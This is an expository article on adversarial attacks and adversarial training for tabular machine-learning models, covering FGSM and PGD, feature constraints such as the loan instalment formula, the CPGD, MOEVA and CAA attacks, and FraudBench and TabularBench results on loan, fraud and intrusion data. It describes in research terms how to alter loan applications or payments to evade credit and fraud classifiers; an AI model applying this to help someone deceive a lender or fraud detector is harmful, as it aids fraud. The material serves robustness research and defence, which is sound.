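# Adversarial training for tabular data and the propagation of attacks across features

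## Adversarial training on images, and what changes in a table

Adversarial training is a method for making a machine-learning model harder to fool. During training, an algorithm alters inputs to make the model get them wrong, and the model then trains on these altered inputs, called adversarial examples, with their correct labels. Researchers developed the method in image recognition, where thousands of pixel changes, each too small to see, can make a network mistake one object for another.

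Many of the models that people have a motive to fool work on tables instead. Banks use these models to score loan applications and stop stolen cards, and security teams use them to spot malicious traffic. Each row of such a table is a record, such as a loan application, and each column is a feature, such as the applicant's income. The columns have different units, and an attacker cannot change some of them. Many also depend on one another, so a change in one feature should carry through to the features that depend on it. *Adversarial training for tabular data with attack propagation* (Melo, Romano and colleagues, 2023) calls this missing step propagation.

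### Threat models

Whether a model is robust depends on who is attacking it. Researchers describe the attacker in a threat model. *Insights on Adversarial Attacks for Tabular Machine Learning* (Dyrmishi, Djilani and colleagues, 2025), a review of 53 papers, divides the threat model into the attacker's goal, knowledge and capabilities.

An untargeted attack succeeds if the model gives any wrong answer, while a targeted attack requires a particular one. With only two classes the distinction disappears, but the direction of the error still matters. A card thief profits when a fraud passes as legitimate, not when a legitimate payment is flagged as fraud. Several tabular studies therefore attack only the records that somebody would want to disguise. Robust accuracy is the share of attacked inputs that a model still classifies correctly, so when only frauds are attacked, it equals recall under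 attack, the share of frauds that the model still catches.

NIST (2025), the US standards institute, calls an attack white-box when the attacker has full knowledge of the system, including the model's architecture and its training data. Few real attackers know this much, but testers assume it because it gives them the worst case, and a defender training a model already has this access. In a black-box attack, the attacker can only submit inputs and read the outputs, sometimes a score and sometimes just a decision. The attacker can query the target repeatedly, adjusting the input after each reply, and NIST reports that recent methods typically need fewer than 1,000 queries. Alternatively, in a transfer attack, the attacker trains a substitute model, attacks it with full access, and submits the result to the real target. Gray-box attacks fall in between. For example, an attacker may know how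 a bank builds its features without knowing its model's parameters.

Tables start to differ from images in what an attacker can change. Melo and colleagues separate the raw features that enter a system, some of which an attacker can set, from the engineered features that the system computes from them. A fraudster can choose the amount of a purchase but cannot directly set the ratio or running total that the bank's software computes from it, although the model may rely mostly on those engineered features.

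### How the method works on images

The early adversarial examples were spam emails rather than images, and NIST's history includes two papers from 2004 that showed how to fool linear spam filters. Research on images grew quickly after 2013, when two groups independently began to find adversarial examples by following a model's gradient. The gradient has one number for each input, which gives the rate at which the model's error changes as that input increases.

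Goodfellow, Shlens and Szegedy (2014), in *Explaining and Harnessing Adversarial Examples*, introduced the fast gradient sign method (FGSM), which needs only one gradient:

$$x_{\text{adv}} = x + \varepsilon \,\operatorname{sign}\big(\nabla_x L(\theta, x, y)\big)$$

Here $x$ is the image, $y$ its correct label, $\theta$ the model's parameters and $L$ the loss, the measure of error that training is meant to reduce. Taking the sign keeps the direction of each gradient entry and discards its size, so every pixel moves by exactly $\varepsilon$ in whichever direction raises the loss. The perturbation budget $\varepsilon$ limits how far an attack may change an input.

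It is a crude step, and it works because small changes add up. In a linear model with $n$ inputs whose weights have average size $m$, the step shifts the output by $\varepsilon m n$. Each input moves by at most $\varepsilon$, but the shift in the output grows with $n$, and a colour image of 224 by 224 pixels has about 150,000 inputs. Goodfellow and colleagues also had a physical reason for choosing a small $\varepsilon$. Storing an image in 8 bits discards any difference below 1/255 of its range, so changes smaller than that should not affect a classifier's output.

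They then trained a network on an equal mixture of clean and FGSM-altered images of handwritten digits, and its error rate on altered images fell from 89.4% to 17.9%. Networks trained on digits with random noise of the same size still misclassified at least 86% of the FGSM examples, because random changes mostly cancel out, while FGSM's changes all push the network's output in the same direction.

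Mądry, Makelov and colleagues (2017), in *Towards Deep Learning Models Resistant to Adversarial Attacks*, put the procedure into the form that most later work uses:

$$\min_{\theta}\; \mathbb{E}_{(x,y)\sim \mathcal{D}}\Big[\max_{\delta \in \mathcal{S}} L(\theta, x+\delta, y)\Big]$$

The inner maximisation is the attack, which searches the set $\mathcal{S}$ of allowed changes to a given input $x$ for the change $\delta$ that increases the loss most. Training is the outer minimisation, which adjusts the parameters $\theta$ so that the average loss over the data $\mathcal{D}$ is small even after the attack. If the loss is small for every change in $\mathcal{S}$, no attack within $\mathcal{S}$ can succeed. The objective offers no protection against changes outside $\mathcal{S}$, so the choice of $\mathcal{S}$ matters a great deal. For images, Mądry and colleagues chose $\mathcal{S}$ to represent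 visual similarity by letting each pixel change by at most $\varepsilon$. This is called an $\ell_\infty$ limit because the $\ell_\infty$ norm of a change is the size of its largest entry.

Nobody can solve the inner problem exactly for a deep network. Projected gradient descent (PGD) approximates it by taking many small FGSM steps:

$$x^{t+1} = \Pi_{x+\mathcal{S}}\big(x^{t} + \alpha\, \operatorname{sign}(\nabla_x L(\theta, x^{t}, y))\big)$$

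1. Start from a random point within the budget around the original input.
2. Compute the gradient of the loss at the current point.
3. Move every input by a small step $\alpha$ in the direction that raises the loss.
4. Clip: if an input has moved further than $\varepsilon$ from its original value, put it back at the edge of the budget. This is the projection, written $\Pi$.
5. Repeat from step 2 a fixed number of times, then train the model on the result with the original label.

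For CIFAR-10, a standard set of small colour photographs in ten classes, Mądry and colleagues used a budget of 8 on the 0–255 pixel scale and seven steps of size 2. Without the random start, a pixel with value 120 reaches 128 after four steps if the gradient keeps pointing upwards. A fifth step would take it to 130, but the clip returns it to 128.

Training against PGD, which repeats the FGSM step, works better than training against FGSM. With a large budget, networks that Mądry and colleagues trained against FGSM overfitted to its narrow range of examples and showed no resistance to PGD. This is called label leakage. FGSM uses the true label to choose its direction, so the altered image can reveal the label, and the trained network then scores too well on altered images. When the researchers restarted PGD from 100,000 random points around each of several images, the final losses clustered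 tightly, with no outliers. They conjectured that a network robust to PGD would resist any attack that relies on gradients alone. Their evidence came from two image datasets, whose inputs are continuous, unlike those of a table.

In 2017, their wide network reached 95.2% accuracy on CIFAR-10 after ordinary training. After adversarial training it reached 87.3% on clean images and 45.8% under a white-box PGD attack of 20 steps. Attacks transferred from an independently trained copy of the network were weaker, reducing accuracy only to 64.2%. *VanillaBench* (Bunzel, 2026), a July 2026 survey of 186 robust image models, lists the most robust CIFAR-10 model at 93.6% on clean images and 75.28% under attack, with the same budget of 8. Robust models in the survey were still less accurate on clean images than conventionally trained models of the same or a similar architecture, by an average of 3.5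 to 17.5 percentage points depending on the benchmark.

### Five assumptions that fail in a table

All of this rests on properties of images so familiar that the formulas do not mention them.

- Every input has the same scale. A step of 2 means the same thing for any pixel, whereas 2 years of age and 2 dollars of income have nothing in common. Rescaling each column to run from 0 to 1 makes the numbers comparable without making the changes equally easy or equally suspicious. Itzhakev, Giloni and colleagues (2024), in *Addressing Key Challenges of Adversarial Attacks and Defenses in the Tabular Domain*, hold that the $\ell_\infty$ norm and the $\ell_2$ norm (ordinary straight-line distance) mean something only when all features are numeric and share a scale.
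- The attacker can change every input. In a table only some features are mutable, meaning that the attacker is able to change them. Dyrmishi and colleagues give date of birth and blood group as examples of features that must stay as they are.
- Every nearby point is a valid input. Any grid of numbers between 0 and 255 is an image, if perhaps an ugly one. Software often stores a category such as employment status as a group of columns with a single 1 and zeros elsewhere (one-hot encoding), and a small gradient step turns 1, 0, 0 into something like 0.95, 0.05, 0.05, which is no status at all. Silva, Maia and colleagues (2026), in *Realistic Robustness Evaluation of Tabular Data Driven Models*, treat a record as invalid if such a group contains anything but zeros and ones, or has two active values, or has none.
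- The model is differentiable. Melo and colleagues, like many who work with tables, use boosted decision trees, which add up the outputs of a long series of if-then trees. The score of such a model moves in jumps. Its gradient is zero almost everywhere and does not exist at the jumps, which leaves PGD without a direction to follow.
- People do not notice small changes. This is what justifies a small $\varepsilon$ in the first place, and *Crafting Imperceptible On-Manifold Adversarial Attacks for Tabular Data* (2025) points out that tables have no comparable intuitive measure of similarity. Dyrmishi and colleagues describe a change from "employed" to "unemployed": it alters one field, yet it may rightly turn an approval into a rejection. The number of columns makes things worse. By the $\varepsilon m n$ formula, a record with twenty features needs much larger changes per feature than an image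 does to shift a linear score by the same amount.

Simonetto, Ghamizi and Cordy (2024), in *Constrained Adaptive Attack*, write the difference as a change to the set of allowed perturbations. For an image the set is

$$\{\delta : \lVert\delta\rVert_p \le \varepsilon\}$$

and for a table it is

$$\{\delta : \lVert\delta\rVert_p \le \varepsilon \ \text{ and }\ x+\delta \models \Omega\}$$

where $\Omega$ is the list of constraints that a valid record must satisfy and the symbol $\models$ means "satisfies". Their constraints are of four types: features that cannot change, upper and lower bounds, data types (continuous, whole-number or categorical), and numerical relations between features. A record that satisfies every constraint on the list is feasible. The word is always relative to a list, since a study can check only the rules that somebody has written down or found in the data.

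The min-max objective stays the same, except that the second set replaces $\mathcal{S}$, but the new set is harder to search. PGD can clip each pixel separately because the image budget is a box. In a table, an equation between three columns restricts the feasible records to a curved surface inside the box, and a step that changes the columns independently will almost always leave that surface.

For example, a loan applicant has an income of 40,000 and wants to borrow 10,000, so the loan-to-income ratio is 0.25. Dividing income by a maximum of 200,000 and the loan by a maximum of 40,000 rescales the record to 0.20, 0.25 and 0.25, with the ratio unchanged. An attack may move each column by up to 0.05. If the model tends to reject high ratios, an attack can lower the ratio to 0.20 and leave the other two columns alone. This stays within the budget, but the resulting application cannot exist,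 because the lender's software calculates the ratio from the loan and the income, which still give 0.25.

An applicant can lower the ratio to 0.20 by declaring an income of 50,000 or by requesting a loan of 8,000, and either change uses up the allowed 0.05 in one column. Doing both lowers the ratio to 0.16, which keeps the income and the loan within the budget but moves the ratio by 0.09. Clipping the ratio back to 0.20 would make the record impossible again, so the attack's designer has to decide whether the budget applies to computed columns.

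Ignoring the formula can also make a model look safer than it is. If an attack raises the income to 50,000 and leaves the ratio at 0.25, the output of a model that relies mainly on the ratio will hardly change. A real applicant who declared 50,000 would also have a lower ratio and might get the loan.

### Three kinds of dependence

The ratio is a computed dependence, meaning that a formula fixes its value from the income and the loan. Itzhakev and colleagues give the example of body mass index, which follows from height and weight, and Dyrmishi and colleagues give a total debt that is the sum of mortgage and credit-card debt. Propagation is exact here because the feature can be recalculated whenever an input changes. Repairing a record by formula relies on this principle, though the calculation becomes harder when a feature aggregates many records. Propagation runs only from the inputs to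 the ratio, since a ratio of 0.20 fits any number of incomes and loans.

Other features have a statistical dependence, which means they tend to move together although no formula connects them. People with higher incomes, for example, usually have more savings. The dependence can also be conditional. In a loan example from Itzhakev and colleagues, a high credit score goes strongly with approval, while for applicants with low scores the outcome depends on other things, such as income or debt. A record that breaks a statistical dependence is unusual but possible, since some retired people have a small income and large savings. An attacker may still prefer to avoid such records, because they may set off a fraud detector.

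In a causal dependence, changing one feature (the parent) changes another (the child), but changing the child does not affect the parent. The usual tool for describing this is a structural causal model, a directed graph in which an equation determines each variable from its parents and a noise term. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Causal Models* traces such modelling to the statistics of the 1920s, particularly the work of the biologist Sewall Wright.

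Much of the work on causal dependence in tables comes from research on algorithmic recourse, which asks what a rejected applicant could change to get a different decision. *On the Fairness of Causal Algorithmic Recourse* (2020) calls treating each column as separate the assumption of independently manipulable features. *Algorithmic Recourse* (2020) gives the example of a loan applicant with a salary of \$75,000 and a bank balance of \$25,000, who would qualify with a salary of \$100,000 or a balance of \$30,000. If the lender's rule is linear, an extra dollar of balance counts as much as five extra dollars of salary. Suppose the applicant saves 30 cents of every extra dollar earned. A raise of \$10,000 then adds \$3,000 to the balance, which counts as another \$15,000 of salary, so the applicant qualifies at \$85,000. If the columns were independent, the applicant would need a raise of \$25,000,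 two and a half times as large. A tester who assumed independence would therefore overestimate how much change it takes to flip a decision, and overrate the model's robustness.

A correlation between two columns does not show which of these calculations to make. *Distinguishing cause from effect using observational data* (2014) illustrates this with weather data. Places at higher altitude are colder, by roughly one degree Celsius per 100 metres, so in a table of weather stations each column predicts the other. A thermometer lifted by a balloon shows a lower temperature, but heating a station does not change its altitude. The size of the effect is also hard to estimate from the table. The mountains in this German dataset are in the south, where low-lying places are warmer than those further north, so latitude alone would make altitude and temperature rise together. A line fitted to the two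 columns would therefore tend to understate how much the air cools with altitude.

Income and savings pose the same problem. They could be correlated because people save part of their income, because savings earn interest, or because both grow with age. All three cases can produce the same correlation, but they differ in how savings change when income rises by 10,000, and in the age case savings don't change at all.

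How a change to one feature should affect the others depends on what the attacker is doing. Someone who invents a whole application wants it to look ordinary, so the savings should match what people with that income usually have, which correlations can estimate. Someone who really takes a second job changes their finances, and the effects on other features follow the causal graph, if anyone knows it or can learn it from data. If an applicant only enters a false income on an otherwise honest form, the ratio changes because the lender computes it, but the savings stay the same.

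Real changes raise a further difficulty because they can alter the correct label. *The Role of Causality in Algorithmic Recourse* (Avasarala, Gupta and colleagues, 2026) contrasts applicants who open dummy credit-card accounts to raise their credit score with applicants who become better able to repay. In the paper's model, an action passes through the causal graph and shifts the features and the true outcome by separately calculated amounts. The min-max objective cannot represent the change in the true outcome, because it keeps the label $y$ fixed while $\delta$ varies. A fixed label is reasonable for a picture of a cat, since a few faint pixel changes leave it a picture of a cat. But when a borrower has actually paid off a debt, the old label may now be wrong, and training on the altered record would then teach the model to reject someone it should accept.

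## Loan applications: attacks that respect the record's arithmetic

Several studies of attacks on tables use records from Lending Club, an American online lender. Simonetto and colleagues used public data on about 1.2 million of its loans, and their models predict from the application whether the borrower will repay. They deleted the columns that the lender could only fill in later, because those would reveal the outcome. One-hot encoding then turned the remaining 28 features into 47 columns. About a fifth of the borrowers defaulted. The data includes only loans that Lending Club accepted, so the models learn who defaults among applicants who had already passed one screening.

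The simulated attacker is a borrower who will default and alters the application to look safe. Simonetto and colleagues treat 19 features as fixed because the lender controls them, and they limit every feature to the range found in the training data. They also list ten relationships between features, three linear and seven non-linear. For example, a borrower cannot have more open accounts than total accounts.

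### The instalment formula

One of the non-linear relationships gives the monthly instalment $I$ on a loan of amount $A$, at a monthly interest rate $r$, over $T$ months:

$$I = A\,\frac{r(1+r)^T}{(1+r)^T-1}$$

For \$10,000 at 1% a month over 36 months, $(1.01)^{36}$ is about 1.4308, the fraction is 0.033214, and the instalment is \$332.14. If the borrower asks for \$9,000 at the same rate and term, the instalment has to fall to \$298.93, so a record with a \$9,000 loan and an instalment of \$332.14 is infeasible. Keeping the \$10,000 but extending the term to 60 months lowers the instalment to \$222.44.

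The formula takes the interest rate as given, although a lender may well quote a different rate for a different loan. A smaller loan is also easier to repay, but the attacks below keep the original label.

### CPGD: rules as penalties

Simonetto, Dyrmishi and colleagues (2022), in *A Unified Framework for Adversarial Attack and Defense in Constrained Feature Space*, first tried ordinary PGD on a neural network trained on the Lending Club data. Simonetto's doctoral thesis, *Enhancing Machine Learning Robustness for Critical Industrial Systems* (2024), gives the full results. On 4,000 loans that had ended in default, PGD changed the prediction for 22.20%, but none of the altered records satisfied the rules. The researchers then passed PGD's output to a mathematical solver to search for a nearby record that did. The solver found one for 2.43% of the loans, but none of those records fooled the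 network.

Their next attempt, constrained projected gradient descent (CPGD), builds the rules into the quantity the attack is meant to increase. Each rule becomes a penalty that is zero when the record satisfies the rule and grows with the size of the violation.

| Rule | Penalty | Example |
|---|---|---|
| $a = b$ | $\lvert a-b\rvert$ | Instalment of 332.14 on a loan that should have 298.93: 33.21 |
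| $a \le b$ | $\max(0,\,a-b)$ | 12 open accounts out of 10 in total: 2 |
| $a < b$ | $\max(0,\,a-b+\tau)$, with $\tau$ tiny | 10 where the value must be below 10: $\tau$ |
| Rule 1 and rule 2 | Sum of the two penalties | The first two violations together: 35.21 |
| Rule 1 or rule 2 | Smaller of the two penalties | A term of 48 months where only 36 or 60 exist: 12 |

CPGD subtracts the penalties from the model's loss and then climbs the result:

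$$L_\Omega(x) = L(\theta,x,y) - \sum_{\omega\in\Omega}\text{penalty}(x,\omega)$$

$$x^{t+1} = \Pi\Big(R\big(x^{t} + \alpha\,\operatorname{sign}\nabla_x L_\Omega(x^{t})\big)\Big)$$

This is the PGD step with the new loss and an added repair function $R$, which corrects violations of rules whose penalties are unsuitable for gradients. $\Pi$ still projects onto the perturbation budget.

CPGD satisfied the rules on 61.68% of the loans and made the network misclassify 22.03%, but it did both on only 9.85%. The two parts of the loss often conflict. Equations are especially hard to satisfy, because a penalty moves the instalment towards \$298.93 without ensuring that it reaches that exact value, and \$299.40 still breaks the rule.

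### MOEVA: evolutionary search

The same researchers also built MOEVA, an evolutionary attack that does not need gradients. Rather than adding everything into one number, it keeps three objectives apart and tries to make each of them small:

$$g_1(x) = h(x), \qquad g_2(x) = \lVert x - x_0\rVert_p, \qquad g_3(x) = \sum_{\omega\in\Omega}\text{penalty}(x,\omega)$$

Here $h(x)$ is the model's estimated probability of default and $x_0$ is the original record. An attack succeeds if $h(x)$ falls below the threshold for rejection, the distance is within $\varepsilon$, and the total penalty is exactly zero. The search runs as follows:

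1. Fill a population with copies of the original record. These satisfy every rule, since they describe a real loan.
2. Pick pairs of records at random and combine them, so that each child takes some columns from one parent and the rest from the other.
3. Change some of the child's values at random, staying within each feature's bounds and leaving immutable features alone.
4. Score all the records on the three objectives. Keep those that no other record beats, meaning that no other record is at least as good on every objective and better on one. Fill any remaining places with records chosen for variety.
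5. Repeat from step 2 for a fixed number of generations.

A record that fools the model but breaks a rule can survive alongside one that obeys the rules but does not fool the model, and a later child may combine the two. MOEVA succeeded on 97.48% of the loans, compared with 9.85% for CPGD. It also works on models without gradients, and fooled a random forest, which takes a vote among many decision trees, on 41.51% of the loans.

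The attack needs a lot of computation. With the settings that Simonetto and colleagues used later, 100 generations of 100 children each, it scores about 10,000 altered records for every loan. An outsider who had to submit each of them to a lender would soon attract attention.

### CAPGD and CAA: repair at every step

In 2024 Simonetto and colleagues went back to the gradient attack and looked for the reasons it had done so badly. Constrained adaptive PGD (CAPGD) keeps CPGD's penalised loss and changes how the attack moves:

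$$z^{k+1} = \Pi\big(x^{k} + \eta^{k}\,\nabla L_\Omega(x^{k})\big)$$

$$x^{k+1} = R_\Omega\Big(\Pi\big(x^{k} + \beta\,(z^{k+1}-x^{k}) + (1-\beta)(x^{k}-x^{k-1})\big)\Big)$$

The first line takes a trial step of size $\eta$. The second blends it with the previous move, using $\beta = 0.75$, to keep some momentum. The step size starts at $2\varepsilon$. At fixed checkpoints, the attack halves it if the loss rose in fewer than three quarters of the moves since the last checkpoint, or if the best loss has stopped improving and the step size was not halved at the previous checkpoint. CAPGD runs twice, once from the original record and once from a random point within the budget, in case the first run gets stuck among infeasible records.

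The repair $R_\Omega$ propagates changes across features. Wherever a rule says that one feature equals a formula, the repair overwrites that feature with the formula's value. Suppose an attack step cuts the loan to \$9,000 and moves the instalment to \$310. The repair makes the record consistent again by replacing \$310 with \$298.93. Removing the repair from CAPGD raised the robust accuracy of TabNet, one of the neural networks tested, from 6.3% to 30.4% on Lending Club, but made no real difference on a phishing dataset or a hospital one.

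Repairing a record can push it outside the budget, as with the loan-to-income ratio. CAPGD pulls the record back at the next projection and then repairs it again. A final check accepts only records that satisfy the rules, change the prediction and stay within $\varepsilon$. The distance includes computed columns such as the instalment, which makes the attack somewhat weaker than a real one, because a borrower has no reason to care how far the instalment moves.

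A subtler weakness is that the gradient treats the loan and the instalment as separate columns, and the repair connects them only after the gradient has set the attack's direction. If a model used the instalment and ignored the loan amount, the attack would lower the instalment, the repair would put it back, and the attack would make no progress, even though a smaller loan would work. Differentiating through the formula would avoid this, because the gradient would then account for the 3.3 cents that each dollar off the loan takes off the instalment.

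Constrained adaptive attack (CAA) runs CAPGD first, then runs MOEVA only on the loans where CAPGD failed. Simonetto and colleagues tested it on five neural networks for tabular data, with an $\ell_2$ budget of 0.5. They attacked only loans that had ended in default and counted infeasible records as failed attacks, so the figures below are the share of defaulted loans that each network still classifies correctly under attack.

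| Network | No attack | CPGD | CAPGD | MOEVA | CAA | Seconds, MOEVA | Seconds, CAA |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| TabTransformer | 69.5% | 69.5% | 27.1% | 10.7% | 7.9% | 124 | 83 |
| RLN | 68.3% | 68.3% | 0.2% | 0.8% | 0.0% | 50 | 10 |
| VIME | 67.0% | 67.0% | 2.6% | 24.1% | 2.4% | 49 | 13 |
| STG | 66.4% | 66.4% | 55.5% | 55.4% | 53.6% | 60 | 57 |
| TabNet | 67.4% | 67.4% | 6.3% | 0.8% | 0.4% | 68 | 23 |

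Under CAA, four of these five networks catch fewer than one defaulter in twelve, though testing with CPGD alone would have made all five look perfectly robust.

Even CAA does not reliably find the worst case. On TabTransformer, raising the budget from 1 to 5 increased robust accuracy from 2.2% to 7.1%, although every record within a distance of 1 is also within 5. Simonetto and colleagues warn that at large budgets the bounds on single features can conflict with the relationships between them, which produces infeasible records. Running MOEVA for longer also made it less effective on this network, because the search discarded successful records along the way, and a population ten times larger fixed the problem. A random forest caught 22.3% of defaulters when MOEVA attacked it directly, but only 5.3% against the most damaging set of records transferred from the neural networks. Robust accuracy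 under any of these attacks is therefore an upper limit on the true value.

### FraudBench: the same attack under four protocols

A tester could also let an ordinary attack run freely and throw away the infeasible results. Zeng, Bi and colleagues (2026), in *FraudBench*, measured how much this choice matters, using four public datasets:

- Lending Club, with the instalment formula, some inequalities and one-hot rules.
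- IEEE-CIS, 590,540 online payments of which 3.5% are fraudulent. Its rules concern one-hot groups, such as the card type, and amounts that cannot be negative.
- Sparkov, about 1.3 million simulated card payments with 0.6% fraud, one-hot rules and ranges.
- CCFD, 284,807 card payments with 0.17% fraud. Its publishers anonymised the features by mixing them together mathematically, so there are no meaningful rules to check, and it serves as a control.

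For each of three random seeds, Zeng and colleagues drew a tenth of each dataset and set aside a fifth of that for testing. The CCFD test set therefore contains only about ten frauds, and results on it vary widely between seeds. The main model is a neural network with two hidden layers. The attack is CAPGD with ten steps and an $\ell_\infty$ budget of 0.1 on standardised features, so it can move a numeric feature by up to a tenth of its standard deviation. If loan amounts had a standard deviation of \$10,000, the attack could lower a loan amount by up to \$1,000.

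The four protocols differ only in how they treat the rules and the attacker's access:

- Protocol A runs the attack without any rules.
- Protocol B takes the records from A and discards the infeasible ones.
- Protocol C1 repairs the record after every step. On Lending Club it recalculates the instalment, and on IEEE-CIS and Sparkov it sets the largest value in each one-hot group to 1 and the others to 0.
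- Protocol C2 does the same and also applies a mutability mask, a list of ones and zeros that multiplies each step, so that features outside the attacker's control stay put.

In symbols, C1 and C2 update the record by

$$x^{t+1} = \Pi_{\mathcal{G}}\big(\Pi_\varepsilon(x^{t}+\Delta^{t})\big)$$

where $\Delta^t$ is the attack's step, $\Pi_\varepsilon$ enforces the budget and $\Pi_{\mathcal{G}}$ repairs the rules. C2 first replaces $\Delta^t$ with $m\odot\Delta^t$, which multiplies it by the mask $m$ column by column. The repair comes last and no check of the budget follows, so here a recalculated instalment may end up outside it.

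Zeng and colleagues score models by PR-AUC, the area under the curve of precision against recall. Precision is the share of flagged records that are bad. A perfect ranking scores 1, and a random one scores about the share of bad records in the data, which is 0.2 for Lending Club. They also count feasible flips, which are records that satisfy all the rules after the attack has changed their prediction. A flip can go in either direction, so the count may include good borrowers whom the model now rejects.

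| | Lending Club | IEEE-CIS | Sparkov | CCFD |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| PR-AUC, no attack | 0.308 | 0.433 | 0.626 | 0.683 |
| PR-AUC, A | 0.105 | 0.075 | 0.005 | 0.598 |
| PR-AUC, B | 0.306 | 0.433 | 0.626 | 0.598 |
| PR-AUC, C1 | 0.105 | 0.079 | 0.440 | – |
| PR-AUC, C2 | 0.105 | 0.412 | 0.501 | – |
| Feasible flips, A and B | 3.7 | 0.0 | 0.0 | 0.0 |
| Feasible flips, C1 | 2,071.0 | 93.7 | 17.0 | – |
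| Feasible flips, C2 | 2,832.3 | 4.3 | 13.0 | – |

On Lending Club, with the same model and budget throughout, filtering records after the attack (Protocol B) leaves an average of 3.7 successful attacks per seed. Repairing the instalment inside the attack raises the average to 2,071.0, and adding the mask raises it to 2,832.3. A bank that used Protocol B would conclude that the attack barely affected its model, because PR-AUC falls only from 0.308 to 0.306. On IEEE-CIS and Sparkov, no attacked record survives the filter, so the score under Protocol B equals the clean score to three decimals.

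The PR-AUC of 0.105 on Lending Club is far below the 0.2 of a random ranking and close to what a model would get by ranking every defaulter below every other borrower. It can hardly fall further, so it does not distinguish between A, C1 and C2 on this dataset, but the number of feasible flips does.

### Why the mask helps on one dataset and hurts on another

On Lending Club, the mask increases the number of successful attacks even though it limits which features the attacker can change. The shares that Zeng and colleagues report imply that the attack flips about 2,830 predictions with or without the mask. Without it, 73% of the flipped records are feasible, and with it all of them are. The repair recalculates the instalment but does not fix violations of other rules, such as the one on open and total accounts. The mask probably prevents these violations by freezing the credit-bureau fields.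 Changing the remaining features, such as the loan amount and the stated income, is enough to flip the predictions.

On IEEE-CIS, the mask cuts the total number of flipped predictions from about 198, 47% of them feasible, to only 4.3. The model relies heavily on fields that the payment company computes internally, which a thief cannot change. On Sparkov, the total falls less, from 17.0 to 13.0.

Feasibility and mutability are therefore separate questions, because an attacker may be unable to produce a particular record that obeys every rule, and may be able to give a feature an invalid value. The IEEE-CIS figure of 4.3 also depends on who writes the mask. Zeng and colleagues call theirs conservative, and the figure would be too low if a thief could indirectly influence the internal scores.

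The protocol can even change which model looks best. Zeng and colleagues compared the neural network with XGBoost, a widely used program for boosted decision trees, using Square Attack, a black-box method that tries random changes and keeps those that help. On IEEE-CIS, the neural network led by 0.109 to 0.037 under Protocol A, but XGBoost led by 0.548 to 0.432 under Protocol B. The comparison is limited because Square Attack may be poor at fooling trees. On CCFD, it left XGBoost with a PR-AUC of 0.774, whereas HopSkipJump, another black-box attack, reduced it to 0.002. However, HopSkipJump looks for the nearest record that gets a different decision, so the two attacks may not have worked within the same budget.

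### Adversarial training and clipping

Zeng and colleagues then tested defences for the neural network under Protocol C2. Adversarial training with CAPGD examples raised the PR-AUC under attack from 0.105 to 0.316 on Lending Club, from 0.412 to 0.453 on IEEE-CIS and from 0.501 to 0.577 on Sparkov. On CCFD, where they used Protocol A, the training made no clear difference.

Surprisingly, the trained model scores higher on Lending Club under attack (0.316) than the undefended model does on untouched records (0.308). The gap is small but larger than the variation between the three seeds. Training on altered records may have made the model better in general, as adding noise to training data sometimes does. Alternatively, the result could reflect label leakage, since CAPGD, like FGSM, uses the true label to choose its direction. Or CAPGD may be too weak to find the trained model's remaining errors.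 Zeng and colleagues did not test the trained model with MOEVA or CAA.

Earlier results support some caution. Simonetto, Dyrmishi and colleagues retrained their Lending Club network on records that MOEVA had altered, but MOEVA's success rate fell only from 97.48% to 85.20%. Their test was harsher because the attack had four times the budget used in training. Retraining did slow MOEVA, which needed about 100 generations to reach a success rate of 84%, compared with 12 against the original network.

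Zeng and colleagues also tried z-score clipping, which moves any numeric value more than three standard deviations from the average back to that limit before it reaches the model. On Lending Club the PR-AUC stayed at 0.105, as expected, because an attack that moves each feature by a tenth of a standard deviation will rarely cross the limit. Clipping lowered the score on IEEE-CIS to 0.367 and on Sparkov to 0.326, perhaps because extreme values are useful evidence of fraud. Averaging the neural network with XGBoost and a logistic regression did not protect Lending Club either, where the PR-AUC was 0.108.

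### Adding rules as a defence

If rules get in an attacker's way, a lender might add more of them. Simonetto, Dyrmishi and colleagues tested this by creating new features from pairs of existing ones:

$$f_e(x) = (\bar f_1 \le x_1)\oplus(\bar f_2 \le x_2)$$

Here $\bar f_1$ and $\bar f_2$ are the averages of the two features in the training data, and $\oplus$ means "exclusive or", so the new feature is 1 if exactly one of the two comparisons is true and 0 otherwise. Suppose the average loan is \$15,000 and the average income is \$70,000. Someone who earns \$60,000 and asks for \$16,000 is above average on the loan only, so the new feature is 1. If an attack lowers the loan to \$14,000, both comparisons are false, and the new feature must change to 0 or the record breaks the added rule.

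The function jumps from one value to the other, so a gradient doesn't show when to change it. The researchers chose pairs from the most important mutable features and capped the number of pairs at a quarter of the number of columns. Lending Club has 47 columns, which allows ten new features built from five old ones. The models performed about as well on ordinary records as before.

| Defence | MOEVA's success, neural network | MOEVA's success, random forest |
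|---|---|---|
| None | 97.48% | 41.51% |
| Adversarial retraining | 82.00% | 3.90% |
| Added rules | 80.43% | 19.73% |
| Both | about 77% | 0.77% |

For the neural network, the added rules worked about as well as retraining. They also cut CPGD's success rate from 9.85% to zero. On botnet traffic, MOEVA's success rate against a neural network fell from 100% to zero, but against a random forest it rose slightly, from 5.41% to 6.63%.

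The attacker in these tests already knew the new features and their rules, so on the Lending Club network the defence fails four times out of five against an informed attacker. Even that figure probably understates the failure rate, because MOEVA uses this information inefficiently. It alters the new features at random, like any other column, and then penalises the records in which their values are wrong. A better attack would change only the original features and recalculate the new ones, as CAPGD does with the instalment, which would satisfy every added rule automatically.

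Real applicants would not have to calculate the extra columns, since the lender's software does it for them. For them, the defended model is still a function of the loan, the income and the other original features. The extra columns add no new information, so they protect the lender only if that function is harder to fool than a model without them.

The perturbation budget may also explain part of the effect. When columns run from 0 to 1, switching one added feature moves the record by a distance of 1, twice the entire budget Simonetto and colleagues used in 2024. An attack under that budget could never move the loan across its average if that switched a feature, but a real borrower could cross it freely. Simonetto acknowledges in the thesis that adaptive attacks could breach the defence.

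## Five benchmark datasets: what adversarial training gains and where it fails

Retraining on MOEVA's records barely helped the Lending Club network, but that was one network on one dataset. For *TabularBench* (2024), Simonetto, Ghamizi and Cordy trained more than 200 neural networks on five datasets, with and without adversarial training, and attacked them with CAA. They looked for public datasets of real records with a yes-or-no outcome and known relationships between features, and found only five.

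| Dataset | Records | Features | Relationships | Class to catch | Its share |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Lending Club loans | 1,220,092 | 28 | 10 | Defaults | 20% |
| Phishing URLs | 11,430 | 63 | 14 | Phishing addresses | 50% |
| Intensive care | 91,713 | 186 | 31 | Deaths | 8.6% |
| Botnet traffic | 198,128 | 756 | 360 | Botnet connections | 0.7% |
| Malware | 17,584 | 24,222 | 7 | Malicious programs | About half |

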